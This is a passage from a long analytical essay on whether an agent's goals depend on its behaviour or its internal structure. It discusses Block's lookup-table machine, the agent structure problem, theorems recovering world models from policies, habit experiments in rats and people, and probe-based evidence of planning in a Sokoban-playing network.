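McDermott then describes how a table could arise without human authors. He assumes that cognitive science might one day produce a program that models Aunt Bertha's mind and has whatever beliefs and intentions she would have, leaving open whether it would be conscious. The program reads a remark, reacts to it using its store of knowledge, updates that store and waits for the next remark. An automatic optimiser can transform it in stages:

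1. It gives the program a separate branch for each remark the judge might type.
2. Within a branch the remark is known, so the optimiser can work out the reply and the updated store of knowledge in advance. It also fixes any random choices.
3. It repeats this for every possible next remark until the hour would be over.
4. It rearranges the result into a list of instructions of the form "if the judge has typed this and then this, reply with that".

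The original program might store the fact that Aunt Bertha's husband is called Herb. In the finished list, that fact appears only in the replies to the conversations where it matters. The optimiser can then delete the store of knowledge.

Compilers routinely make small changes of this kind, for example by replacing a calculation with its result when the numbers are known beforehand. McDermott sees no plausible point in the series at which the program would stop being intelligent, given that its abilities never change. He concludes that if the original program has mental states, so does the table.

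For goals, it is possible to suggest one. On the tic-tac-toe board from the earlier example, crosses can play 7, 8 or 9. An optimiser could turn the planner into the list-reader in two steps:

| Program | What it has stored for this board | What it does when the board comes up |
|---|---|---|
| Original planner | nothing | searches ten further boards, scores the three moves and plays the best |
| Partly optimised | 7: −1, 8: 0, 9: 1 | compares the three scores and plays the best |
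| Fully optimised | 9 | plays 9 |

The search disappears in the first step and the comparison of options in the second. Supporters of the structural account can say that the program lost its goal at one of these steps, or that it became less goal-directed by degrees, like the planner that stores its moves. Optimising a program preserves its outputs, but the two sides disagree about whether it also preserves goals or intelligence. The fact that the program's abilities stay the same makes a change in processing irrelevant only if the behavioural account is true.

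McDermott's claim that the transformations are "perfectly mindless" is also questionable. To fill in the branch for a remark, the optimiser has to work out how the model would react to it, and it is hard to see how it could do this without going through the model's reasoning in advance. If that reasoning is thought when the model runs normally, it should also be thought when the optimiser carries it out. McDermott ruled out the actors' table because it records the actors' thinking, and the finished table would record the model's thinking in much the same way.

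McDermott's criticism of one common argument against the table is more successful. In a textbook, David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson compare Block's machine to a person who can find square roots only by looking them up and so doesn't fully understand what a square root is. McDermott replies that this treats the part of a computer that does the looking up as if it were a person, when the whole table should be compared with Aunt Bertha. At a certain point in a conversation, the table may be in a state that corresponds to her remembering that the judge asked her three arithmetic problems, but it is never in a state that corresponds to remembering that it looked up its replies.

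This correspondence causes a problem when we apply it to goals. The mouse that loves cheese and always chooses well behaves the same as the mouse that hates cheese and always chooses wrongly. If an optimiser turned their programs into tables, both tables would have the same two lines, one for cheese on the left and one for cheese on the right. If optimising a program preserves its goals, then one of these identical tables has the goal of getting the cheese and the other has the goal of avoiding it. Someone could accept this by making goals depend on a system's history, as Butlin does, or could say that there is no fact about which goal either table has. On both views, what the optimised table is now does not give it one particular goal. McDermott's argument about intelligence avoids this problem because, on his assumptions, any program that could model Aunt Bertha's conversation well enough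 would presumably be intelligent, whatever its goals.

McDermott shows that a table need not get its replies from human authors, so Block can't explain its lack of intelligence just by crediting its programmers. In his footnote about the cosmic accident, Block had already attributed that lack mainly to the simplicity of the processing. A defender of the table has to argue that such simple processing could be enough for thought or for a goal. The possibility of optimising a mind into a table doesn't show that it could.

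### Whether the machine speaks for itself

Hanoch Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, agrees with Block that the machine isn't intelligent, but thinks this is because of its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. He concludes that the example supports a version of behaviourism. He cites Wittgenstein's view that, as far as psychology is concerned, there could be chaos inside a person.

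Ben-Yami finds fault with the machine's behaviour, even though its replies are the same as Aunt Bertha's. He compares the machine to a man who courts someone by reciting romantic lines that another man whispers to him. The suitor says the right words at the right moments, but in a sense he isn't speaking for himself. If reciting and speaking for oneself are different kinds of behaviour, then Aunt Bertha and the machine never behaved identically, and Block can't infer from comparing them that processing matters.

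A similar ambiguity affects physical actions. In a later paper, included in the readings for MIT's *24.09x Minds and Machines*, Block points out that the same series of motions might be throwing if it had one mental cause and a dance to shake off ants if it had another. So "behaviour" can mean either the movements or the action somebody performs by making them. Aunt Bertha and the machine have the same policy because they produce the same words, even if she means them and the machine only recites them. Ben-Yami's reply may therefore save behaviourism if "behaviour" means actions, but it doesn't support the view that systems with the same *policy* must be equally goal-directed. Someone could accept his reply and still say that the planner is trying to win while the list-reader is only repeating somebody else's moves.

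The reply does show that Block's conclusion about processing doesn't follow immediately from his verdict on the machine. A suitor's words might not be his own because of where they came from, whatever was going on inside him when he said them. The accidental machine is a harder case for Ben-Yami. Nobody whispered its lines or wrote them down, so if it is still unintelligent, it can't be because it is repeating another person's words.

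## Whether a general agent could be replaced by a table

Ngo doubted that two generally intelligent systems could behave identically without doing "basically the same cognition", unless one was an infinite lookup table. This doubt doesn't affect Block's argument, which only needs his machine to be logically possible. But Shimi wanted a concept to use on AI systems that people might build, so for him it matters whether such pairs could exist in practice.

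Ngo's remark combines two claims: that nobody can build a complete table for a general agent, and that any duplicate somebody can build will think in much the same way as the original. If the first is true and the second is false, Shimi and Ngo could still disagree about some pairs of systems, but neither system in such a pair would be a table.

### How big the table would be

A very simple agent might receive one of 10 possible observations at each step and run for 100 steps. A table that replaced it would need an entry for every possible history of observations. There are 10 histories after the first step, 100 after the second and 10^100 after the last. The shorter histories together add about a ninth to that last number. The agent's own actions don't lengthen the table, because a deterministic agent's past actions follow from its observations. McDermott shortens his table for Aunt Bertha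 in this way, listing the judge's remarks but not her earlier replies.

The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms, so each atom would have to store 10^20 entries. A conversation would need a far larger table. McDermott lets the judge type up to 500 characters at a time. Even with only the 26 letters and a space, the judge could type more than 10^715 different opening remarks of the full length, so the entries for the opening remarks alone would make the table too big.

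A table can be much shorter if many histories call for the same response. A thermostat can run forever on a two-line table because its response depends only on the present temperature. Similarly, a table for the agent could list its possible memory states instead of its histories, but there would also be far too many of these to list. Even a computer with one kilobyte of memory has 8,192 bits, which can be set in 2^8192 ways, or about 10^2466.

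A finite table would have been enough for Ngo. In *Against strong bayesianism*, an essay from earlier in 2020, he describes a version of Block's machine that stores the best action for every sequence of inputs that takes less than a million years to observe. If it received one of ten possible observations each second, the number of entries would be about 32 trillion digits long. Ngo says nobody could come close to building it. He compares it to what reinforcement learning researchers call an optimal tabular policy, which can be calculated for some tiny environments but is too large to learn in any others.

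An agent that lived forever, and whose response could depend on anything it had observed, would need an infinite table. The million-year table is finite, and it can't be built only because the universe is too small to hold it. Either way, Ngo's first claim holds for any agent whose behaviour depends on its past in a rich and open-ended way.

### Tables that play perfect chess

People have built such tables for some difficult tasks. A chess *endgame tablebase* gives the result of perfect play from every position with only a few pieces left. Complete tablebases cover up to seven pieces, counting both kings. There are about 424 trillion positions with exactly seven pieces. The Syzygy tablebase, a compact version, stores their results in about 18 terabytes, which fits on one or two large hard drives.

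Programs compute these tables backwards:

1. Mark every checkmate as a loss for the side to move.
2. Mark a position as a win if some move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent.
3. Mark a position as a loss if every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent.
4. Repeat the last two steps until nothing changes, and mark whatever is left as a draw.

A capture leads to a position with fewer pieces, so the program needs the smaller tables first.

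The finished Syzygy tables record whether each position is won, drawn or lost, along with information about how many moves remain until the next capture or pawn move. They don't list the moves to play, so a program tries each legal move, looks up the resulting position, and picks the best. The partly optimised tic-tac-toe player was similar, since it stored a score for each move but still compared them. A table could store the best moves instead, and a program using it would be a pure list-reader that never makes a mistake in endings that grandmasters get wrong.

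Going from seven chess pieces to eight multiplies the number of positions by about 90. John Tromp estimates that the whole game has about 4.8 × 10^44 legal positions, roughly 10^30 times as many as there are with seven pieces and more than anyone could ever store. Yet chess is unusually well suited to a table because, unlike in running errands, the rules never change and nearly everything that matters is visible on the board.

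Tablebases therefore show that a table can replace a planner in a task people find very hard, if the task is narrow enough. They aren't evidence that a table could replace a general agent.

### Different programs with the same outputs

Ngo's second claim is about duplicates that are small enough to build. For example, two programs can sort a list of 100 digits in different ways. *Insertion sort* takes the digits one at a time and moves each back past any larger ones. *Counting sort* counts how many 0s there are, how many 1s and so on, then writes out that many of each, without ever comparing two digits. Given 3, 1, 3, 0, insertion sort builds up the lists 3, then 1 3, then 1 3 3, and then 0 1 3 3. Counting sort finds one 0, one 1 and two 3s, and writes 0 1 3 3.

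There are 10^100 possible lists, so a table of the answers would be as impossible as the one for the simple agent. Yet each program takes only a few lines of code. Mathematicians can prove that the programs always agree without having to check every input, as they can for Xu's two automata.

Whether the two sorting programs do "basically the same cognition" depends on how we describe them. Both put a list in order, but only one compares digits. "It compares digits" is about as abstract as "it searches through possible games", so by Ngo's own standard the two programs probably differ. But nobody would call one more goal-directed than the other. Swapping one for the other inside a general agent would not change the agent's policy or goals. The example disproves Ngo's claim if we take it literally, but it gives the two sides nothing to disagree about.

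In a simple game, two players take turns removing one, two or three counters from a pile, and whoever takes the last counter wins. One program searches every way the game could continue, as the tic-tac-toe planner does, and chooses the best move, taking the fewest counters if several moves are equally good. There are 223,317 possible games from a pile of 21 counters. The other program divides the number of counters in the pile by four and takes as many counters as the remainder, or one if there is no remainder.

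The second program always leaves its opponent a multiple of four if it can. Whether the opponent then takes one, two or three counters, the program takes enough to bring the total for the two moves to four. This leaves a multiple of four again, until nothing is left. Only one move from a winning position leaves a multiple of four, so the searching program must find the same move. From a losing position every move is equally bad, and both programs take one counter. They therefore make the same move from a pile of any size. No finite table could list a move for every pile, because there is no largest pile.

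By Hubinger and colleagues' definition, only the searching program is an optimiser, because the dividing program considers no alternatives and contains nothing that represents winning. The two programs differ in exactly the way that matters to the structural account, yet neither is a lookup table. So Ngo's exception for tables is too narrow, at least for simple tasks.

Ngo could fairly reply that he was talking about *general* intelligence. The dividing program works because somebody noticed a pattern in this particular game. If players may take up to four counters, the program must divide by five. If whoever takes the last counter loses, it must leave one more than a multiple of four. As in Shah's example, the searching program could take the new rules as input, but the dividing program would need a new trick each time. A system that could find such tricks itself in any game would be doing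 something that looks a lot like reasoning. This makes Ngo's claim plausible for general agents but doesn't prove it, because nobody has shown that every compact description of a general agent's behaviour must include planning.

### Whether capable systems must plan

Jeremy Gillen and mattmacdermott disagree about a similar question in a dialogue they published unfinished. They imagine a spectrum of programs. At one end, a program repeats a memorised sequence of actions. At the other, it chooses every action on the spot by reasoning backwards from the outcome it wants. In between are programs that have memorised more abstract patterns and can use them in situations that resemble their training.

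Gillen thinks an AI system that can do six months of original research must be close to the planning end. Researchers keep running into new obstacles, and they have to notice what they don't know, find it out and use it. A system that had learned to do this in thousands of different contexts would probably do it in most others too.

His opponent thinks learning often works the other way. A system becomes more capable by storing the results of more and more useful computation, so it may rely more on memory as it improves. For example, a chess program that searches with very good learned estimates of each position plays much better than one that searches with a few crude rules, but it need not search more. A single system might also look ahead when it plays chess but repeat jokes it has heard without considering their effect.

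Gillen answers at one point that "consequentialist algorithms are just whatever ones produce consequentialist behavior", where consequentialist behavior means staying on course for an outcome despite new obstacles. If we use the word that way, the dividing program runs a consequentialist algorithm, and Ngo's second claim is true by definition for any two systems that stay on course equally well. But the claim would then leave open whether both systems search.

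If Gillen's opponent is right, two equally capable systems might use very different mixtures of memory and search. Their policies would probably differ, because stored habits and planning tend to fail in different situations. The dispute between Gillen and this opponent is therefore about systems that act *nearly* alike, which are much easier to build than exact duplicates.

### From behaviour to structure

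In 2019 Scott Garrabrant, a researcher in the mathematical theory of agents, asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. He had in mind an architecture that has a goal and a model of the world, and searches for an output that the model predicts will achieve the goal. He didn't think a giant lookup table was directly a counterexample, because the only way to produce a good one might be to search for it with an agent-like program. A program that printed every possible table wouldn't be a counterexample either, since picking out the right one would require an agent-like process.

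In his fuller version, therefore, the architecture must be in the program, in its history, or in the process that brought it to someone's attention. Chess tablebases fit this well, and so does the dividing program, because it took a mathematician to find its rule. But this version doesn't help decide whether the list-reader has a goal, because the behavioural and structural accounts are both compatible with a planner in its history.

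*Agent structure problem*, a short online summary, describes the idea as a "pre-formal conjecture" that a system with agent-like behaviour *probably* has agent-like structure. Alex Altair tried to make it more exact in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, which came out of a research project in early 2024. His working hypothesis is that an agent has three parts: a model of the world, a planning module and a representation of its values. He then proposes the following procedure:

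1. Take a large class of policies and a large class of environments.
2. Run every policy in every environment for a certain time and measure how well it does overall.
3. Discard the policies that do badly.
4. Ask how much agent structure the remaining ones must have.

The environments have to be varied. If they were all mazes without loops, a policy that kept to the left-hand wall would always get out without having anything like the three parts.

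Altair notices that a lookup table could survive this procedure, since any successful policy might have a table version. He suggests two ways to exclude tables. One is to limit the length of a policy's description. A table would soon exceed the limit, while a compressed version of the same behaviour might be short enough. The shorter policy would then, he suggests, have the structure of the compression. The limit can't be too strict, because no ten-line program could do well everywhere.

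The other way is to require robustness. For any finite table, a larger class of environments may produce observations for which the table has no row. This requirement excludes tables with gaps, but a complete table performs exactly as well as the planner in every environment, so only the limit on length can separate the two.

That limit amounts to assuming Ngo's first claim, and it doesn't settle whether everything small enough is an agent. The dividing program is tiny, so only a more varied set of games would exclude it. Altair says his proposal isn't yet a conjecture because he hasn't defined most of the terms, including "agent structure". He also allows that some policies might perform perfectly in the long run with no agent structure.

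### Recovering a model of the world

Mathematicians have made more progress on one of Altair's three parts, the model of the world. *Math for AI safety* (2026) introduces the idea by contrasting a thermostat, which controls the temperature only while the mechanisms around it stay the same, with an agent that keeps succeeding after somebody rewires them. Such an agent would need to keep track of which mechanism does what.

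Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, study agents that succeed at many different goals in one environment. They make these assumptions:

- The environment has finitely many states, and the agent can see which one it is in.
- The agent has at least two actions and can get from any state to any other.
- The probability that an action leads from one state to another never changes.
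- The agent's policy is deterministic and takes a goal as part of its input.

A goal is a sequence of things to achieve now, next or eventually, or a choice between such sequences. A goal's *depth* is the number of steps in its longest sequence. For every goal of depth *n* or less, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is a failure rate.

The theorem says that the policy of any such agent determines an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P, and that for *n* greater than 1

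|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ].

If an action works 70% of the time and the agent has a failure rate of 10%, the estimate is within 0.07 of the true probability for goals of depth 101 and within about 0.02 for goals of depth 1,001. The *world model* is the full set of these estimates.

The proof gives the agent a choice between two bets. Suppose a robot has to push a stiff door that opens 70% of the time. An observer offers it a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways. The robot first presses a red or a blue button, then pushes the door ten times. If it pressed red, it succeeds if the door opens at most *r* times, and if it pressed blue, it succeeds if the door opens more than *r* times.

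| *r* | Red succeeds | Blue succeeds | Better button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | blue |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | blue |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | red |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | red |

A robot that is good at achieving its goals will switch from blue to red when *r* reaches 7. From this, the observer can infer that the door opens about seven times in ten, without seeing the door or looking inside the robot. More pushes give a finer estimate, while a higher failure rate makes the switching point less precise.

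Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is only good at goals it must achieve immediately after its first action, we can't learn anything useful about the probabilities from its policy. Such an agent can succeed by knowing which action is best without knowing how good that action is.

They also tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's conditions. The recovered models were still fairly accurate on average and became more accurate as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

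### The same model from a table and a planner

The procedure for recovering the model takes only the agent's policy as input. A planner and a complete table have the same policy, so the procedure recovers the same model from both and can't distinguish them. Richens and colleagues say they have proved that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it for anything, such as planning.

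If "contains a world model" means that someone could work out the model from the policy, then the table contains one too. This weakens any argument that the table has no goal because it has no information about the world. A supporter of the structural account has to argue that having a goal requires the information to be in a form the system uses to compare outcomes, and the theorem does not cover that requirement.

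A table covering every goal would be impossible to build. Cifuentes (2026) calculates in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* that the number of goals of depth *n* grows roughly as 2 to the power 2^(*nk*), where *k* is the number of states multiplied by the number of actions. With 20 states and 5 actions, there are about 2 to the power 2^100 goals even at a depth of one.

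But the proof only uses goals that are bets like the one about the door. In the environment with 20 states and 5 actions, there are 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 possible transitions. If each bet involves 50 attempts, *r* can take 51 values, which makes 102,000 bets. A table could store the right button for each one. It would also need 400 entries giving the next action on the way from any state to any other, so that it could return for another attempt. This table would fit easily on a phone and do as well as any planner on every bet. The theorem's method would then recover a world model from it.

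Somebody could also compress the table. For each transition, the right answer is blue up to some value of *r* and red above it, so the table only needs to store the value where the answer changes. This replaces the 102,000 answers with 2,000 numbers. Each number divided by 50 is close to the probability of its transition, so the compressed table is an explicit world model.

This is a small example of Altair's suggestion that the structure of a compressed table becomes the structure of the policy. It also gives Ngo some support, since a duplicate small enough to build may have to store facts about the world in much the same form as the original. But although the compressed table has a model of the world, it doesn't plan with it, and still chooses its button by comparing *r* with a stored number.

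### Newer results

Three papers from 2026 change the theorem's assumptions. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that no realistic agent is competent at everything. They consider agents that look only at their present state and their goal. They prove that if such an agent is not optimal, then for any success rate one asks for, it will fall below that rate on some sufficiently deep goal. They therefore check one transition at a time, using goals that depend only on that transition. For an action that works 70% of the time, with a depth of 50 and a failure rate of 5%, their formula guarantees an error below 0.023, compared with 0.095 for Richens and colleagues' formula. An agent may thus model some transitions accurately, such as opening a door it uses every day, and model everything else very badly.

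Cifuentes extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and to environments that the agent can't fully see. The failure rate now has to be below one half, since an agent that tossed a coin for every bet could otherwise pass without revealing anything. Surprisingly, the best policy for the test goals makes one sensible choice at the start and then moves at random. This works because the goals have no deadline, so a random walk will eventually get wherever it needs to go. A system can therefore meet the theorem's standard of competence while moving at random nearly all the time. Cifuentes points out that the agent only has to work out which bet is more likely to succeed, and that the result might fail if the agent also had to be quick.

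Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, comes closest to a claim about what is inside an agent. It assumes only that the agent does well on average over a set of bets. Nayebi proves that if two histories call for clearly different predictions, and the bets test for the difference, the agent must usually be in different memory states after them. This doesn't exclude a lookup table, because a table that uses the whole history as its key is in a different state after every history.

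Nayebi also shows that if two nearly perfect agents draw no unnecessary distinctions, they must sort situations into the same groups, though they may label the groups differently. This is the closest thing to a proof of Ngo's second claim. The condition about unnecessary distinctions excludes the table, which distinguishes between many histories that require the same response. But two agents can sort situations in the same way and still use different methods to choose their actions. In the game with counters, both programs could remember only the size of the pile, and one would still search through 223,317 games while the other did a single division.

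## Systems that match only on the cases observed

In practice, people can't compare two systems' complete policies. They see the systems act alike for a while and have to guess whether that will continue. If the systems work differently inside, they may respond differently to some later input.

The maze-solvers from *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness*, which Shimi expected to match only in some mazes, are a simple case. Suppose one program follows a single rule of thumb, taking the leftmost passage at every junction and turning round at dead ends. The other uses depth-first search. It records the squares it has visited and always takes the leftmost passage it hasn't tried. When it reaches a dead end or a visited square, it goes back to the last junction with an untried passage.

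In a maze without loops, the two programs take exactly the same steps, so they could run through thousands of such mazes without differing. If they arrive at a crossroads heading north, both turn west. If that passage is a dead end, both come back heading east. Both then go north, because that passage is now the leftmost and is also the next one the searching program hasn't tried.

The two programs behave differently in a corridor that forms a ring, with the cheese down a passage that leads inwards. If they go round clockwise, the opening is on their right. The program with the rule of thumb goes past it and circles forever. The searching program also goes past it, but when it gets back to its starting square, it finds that square in its record, retraces its steps to the opening and reaches the cheese. Someone could predict this difference by reading the code, because only one program keeps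 a record of where it has been, but not by watching the programs' moves in mazes without loops.

Xu conjectures that if the goals are complicated enough and the environments diverse enough, an agent that tends to achieve its goals will contain an explicit optimisation process. He leaves open how much past optimisation an agent could store as rules of thumb. Shimi broadly agrees with Xu's conjectures for sufficiently competent and general systems. If the conjectures are right, an agent's success in mazes is evidence of search when the mazes vary widely, but not when they are a thousand mazes without loops.

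### AlphaGo with and without its search

AlphaGo and its value network both play Go well, but Ngo thought that knowing which one searches would help to predict their moves on new boards. They might differ in a *ladder*, where one player keeps threatening to capture a group of stones and the other keeps extending it, so that the group zigzags across the board. Whether the group escapes can depend on a single stone near the far edge. The full program can play out the chase to its end, but the network has to evaluate the position without looking ahead. We should therefore expect the network to make more mistakes in unusual ladders, although it may have learned to evaluate common ones correctly. Giving the full program more time might also change its move, but the network's ratings would stay the same.

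### Rats that press a lever for food

Dickinson's distinction between goal-directed action and habit also concerns animals that may act alike for a long time. A rat that presses a lever out of habit and a rat that presses it to get food will both keep pressing as long as they are hungry and pressing produces food.

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, separated the two explanations as follows:

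1. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food, and also gave them another kind that did not depend on pressing.
2. They then conditioned an aversion to one of the foods. For the experimental group this was the food they had worked for, and for the control group it was the free food.
3. They gave the rats the lever again, but pressing it no longer produced any food.

The rats with an aversion to the food they had worked for pressed less than the others, whether the two foods had come on separate days or alternated within each session.

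The final test involved no food, so a rat could not learn during it that pressing now led to something unpleasant. It had to combine two things it had learned separately, that pressing brought this food and that this food was now bad. Later tests confirmed that the control rats had an aversion about as strong, so the difference between the groups came from which food they disliked.

Adams then found that moderately trained rats press less when the food loses its value, but rats given much more training carry on pressing. The two groups may therefore behave alike until somebody devalues the food.

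Later experiments have not always found this effect of training. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* refers to a long series of successful replications. But *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* notes that in many studies actions did not become habitual even after extensive training. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats that had worked for alcohol in at least 100 sessions still pressed less if they had just had some.

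Iguchi and colleagues (2017), in *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, found a more complicated pattern. They trained groups of 11, 11 and 10 rats for 2, 8 and 16 days, then devalued the food by letting the rats eat it for an hour before the test. Only the rats trained for 8 days pressed less as a result. Rats can therefore keep pressing for devalued food very early in training, before they have had much chance to form a habit through repetition.

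Even where overtraining has an effect, the cause may be how often the rats have eaten the food while hungry, rather than the extra pressing. *Motivational control after extended instrumental training* reports an experiment in which rats learned to press while hungry and later took the test when they were not. Moderately trained rats pressed less only if they had eaten the pellets without being hungry before the test, and so could learn that the pellets were now worth less to them. This experience made no difference to overtrained rats. A further study attributed this to how often they had eaten the pellets while hungry, rather than to how much they had pressed.

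### Habits that may not be habits

The effect has been even harder to find in people. In 2009 Tricomi and colleagues trained 16 people for one day and 15 for three days to press keys for snacks, then let them eat one of the snacks until they were full. Those trained for three days kept pressing for that snack, while the others pressed less. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five failed attempts to produce habits by extra training, two of them with Tricomi's task.

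In one of their experiments, 74 students learned to press foot pedals to avoid electric shocks to their wrists. Some had 6 practice trials and others had 99. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the students that it would receive no more shocks. Students who had 99 trials were no more likely than those who had 6 to keep pressing the pedal that had become pointless.

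Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, cite three failed replications of the 2009 study, including de Wit and colleagues' attempts. In their own version, with 107 people, one outcome changed from earning money to losing it, and three days of training again had no more effect than one. The title of Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues' *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (2025) indicates that another test for habits, in which pressing begins to prevent the reward, did not show the expected change either.

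Some participants in these studies keep pressing after the devaluation, and other researchers had concluded that a single day of training was enough to give them a habit. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues think most of them were still acting for a goal. Participants in the snack studies knew they wouldn't have to eat the snacks they earned, so they might have wanted to save them for later. In data from two of those studies and in the experiment with money, participants were more likely to look habitual if the devaluation had not worked well on them. In the money experiment, those who had misunderstood the instructions were also more likely to look habitual.

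The test for habits therefore requires knowing whether the person still wants the outcome. This is a practical version of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because someone who presses out of habit for an unwanted snack acts just like someone who presses on purpose for a wanted one. Making the snack disgusting can usually distinguish them, because the person acting for a goal should then stop.

Given these findings, overtraining is an unreliable way to produce habits, especially in people. The findings cast less doubt on Adams and Dickinson's original result that rats can adjust their pressing to what they have learned about the food. But continued pressing alone doesn't show that a rat or a person has no goal.

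### How much an observer can predict

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, calculate how much an observer can learn from watching a system in one environment about what it will do in another. They assume the following:

- The system's behaviour fits some causal model of the world, which specifies what depends on what and therefore what would happen if somebody intervened.
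- The system chooses the action with the highest expected utility according to this model.
- The system is *grounded*, meaning that its model correctly predicts the results of each possible decision in the environment where the observer watches it.
- The observer can see its decisions, their results and the utility it receives.

They make no claim about the system's actual internal workings. The model only has to represent them in a way that matches its behaviour.

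Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, here called A and B. Unseen causes divide the patients into five equally large groups:

| Group | Blood pressure under control? | Well after A? | Well after B? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no | yes |
| 2 | no | no | yes |
| 3 | no | yes | no |
| 4 | yes | yes | yes |
| 5 | no | no | no |

B works for three groups and A for two, so the AI prefers B. Now suppose all patients also take a drug that controls their blood pressure. Nothing changes for groups 1 and 4, but nobody has seen how the other three groups respond to either treatment when their blood pressure is controlled. The AI's model might predict that B would then work for groups 3 and 5, and A for none of the three, which gives B a success rate of 80% and A 20%. Or the model might predict that A would work for all three and B for none, which gives A 80% and B 40%.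 Both models fit everything the observer has seen, but the AI would choose B with the first and A with the second.

The observer can still bound how much better the AI expects B to be than A. Groups 1 and 4 give B a lead of 0.2, because B works for both and A for only one. The other three groups could add anything from −0.6 to 0.6, so the total lead is between −0.4 and 0.8. Without any data, it could have been anywhere from −1 to 1. Since the lead may be positive or negative, the observer can't rule out either treatment.

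More generally, let *q* be the fraction of patients whose blood pressure is already under control, and let *a* be the lead that B gets from them. Then the AI's estimate of B's lead with the new drug satisfies

*a* − (1 − *q*) ≤ lead ≤ *a* + (1 − *q*).

If *q* were 0.9 and *a* were still 0.2, the lead would be between 0.1 and 0.3, and the observer could be certain that the AI would choose B. An agent is more predictable in familiar circumstances and when the observer has watched it in several different environments. But if the AI knows that something about blood pressure has changed but not what, the limits go back to −1 and 1 and the observer can't rule anything out.

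The prediction also depends on knowing what the AI is trying to achieve. The AI might have developed a measure of health that differs from the one the observer records. If at least 90% of the patients recorded as well are also well by the AI's measure, B's lead could be as low as −0.64. With no assumption about how the two measures are related, the lead could again be as low as −1.

The AI's beliefs about fairness are even harder to infer. Bellot and colleagues say the AI believes a decision is fair if, according to its model, the patient would have done equally well as a member of a different social group. They prove that behaviour in the original environment can never show that the AI believes its decisions are unfair, or even that it believes they are close to fair. Beliefs about harm are easier to narrow down. In the example, the fraction of patients the AI thinks would be well on A but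 not on B must be between 0 and 0.4.

These limits are compatible with the theorem of Richens and colleagues, which recovers a model of the world from a policy. The theorem applies when an observer can see how an agent would respond to any of a large set of specially chosen goals, while here the observer only sees what it does in familiar circumstances. Bellot and colleagues attribute the uncertainty to a lack of information about the AI's internal mechanisms, but it is equally due to a lack of information about the rest of its policy, since seeing what the AI prescribes to patients on the new drug would show which treatment it prefers. Beliefs about fairness may be an exception, because an AI that chooses only by expected utility might never act on them, and then even its complete policy might not reveal them.

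### Finding plans inside a network

If behaviour is not enough to tell whether a system has goals, researchers can look inside it. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) examined a neural network that plays Sokoban in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. In this puzzle, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an eight-by-eight board. The player can't pull boxes, so a careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve.

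The network had learned Sokoban from 250 million moves of play, without being given an explicit model of the game. Networks of this type play Sokoban very well, and they do better when given extra time to compute before moving. This suggests planning, but a complicated set of rules of thumb might produce the same behaviour. Bush and colleagues therefore looked for evidence that the network forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and uses them to choose its moves.

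They began by training *linear probes*, simple classifiers that use weighted sums of the numbers inside a network. Each of the network's three layers holds 32 numbers for every square of the board. One probe used these numbers to predict whether the player would later push a box off that square and in which direction. Another predicted whether and from where the player would next step onto it. Both did far better than probes given only the board, so the network contained easily extracted information about its future moves.

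When Bush and colleagues drew the predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. The network does three rounds of computation before each move, and over these rounds the paths grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Some paths led to an obstacle, and the network replaced them with longer ones. When the player had to stand still for five moves, the predictions became more accurate over the 15 extra rounds.

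A probe can find information that a network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also tried to change the plans. They designed levels with a short route and a long one, where the network would normally take the short one. They then added the probes' own weights to the numbers for certain squares, so that the network would represent the short route as one it would never take and the long route as the one to start on. There were 200 levels in which the player had to walk the long way round and 200 in which it had to push a box the long way. For comparison, they repeated this with weights from untrained, random probes. The table gives the percentage of attempts in which the network solved the level by the long route:

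| Layer changed | Walking, trained probe | Walking, random probe | Pushing, trained probe | Pushing, random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The changes worked very well for walking and less well for pushing, particularly in the first layer. Results from the random probes varied widely but were much worse on average. This is good evidence that the network uses the plans. The evidence that it evaluates them is weaker, because it comes mainly from examples in which the network seemed to replace a bad plan with a better one. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a different kind of network and in a small version of Pac-Man, but they say it is still unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

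Someone who can read these plans can predict where a box will go several moves before the network pushes it, and has some reason to expect the network to cope with unfamiliar boards. Bush and colleagues give examples of the network forming plans on boards with extra boxes and on boards where walls appeared or vanished during play, although it had trained on neither kind.

### Why both accounts can accept this evidence

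Internal structure thus helps predict behaviour not yet observed. Shimi never denied this, and expected researchers to study structure in practice. He could treat the Sokoban network's plans as evidence of how it would act on other boards, and say that its goal-directedness consists in how it would act. A supporter of the structural account could say that the plans are part of what makes the network goal-directed, and that its success on new boards is evidence that it has those plans.

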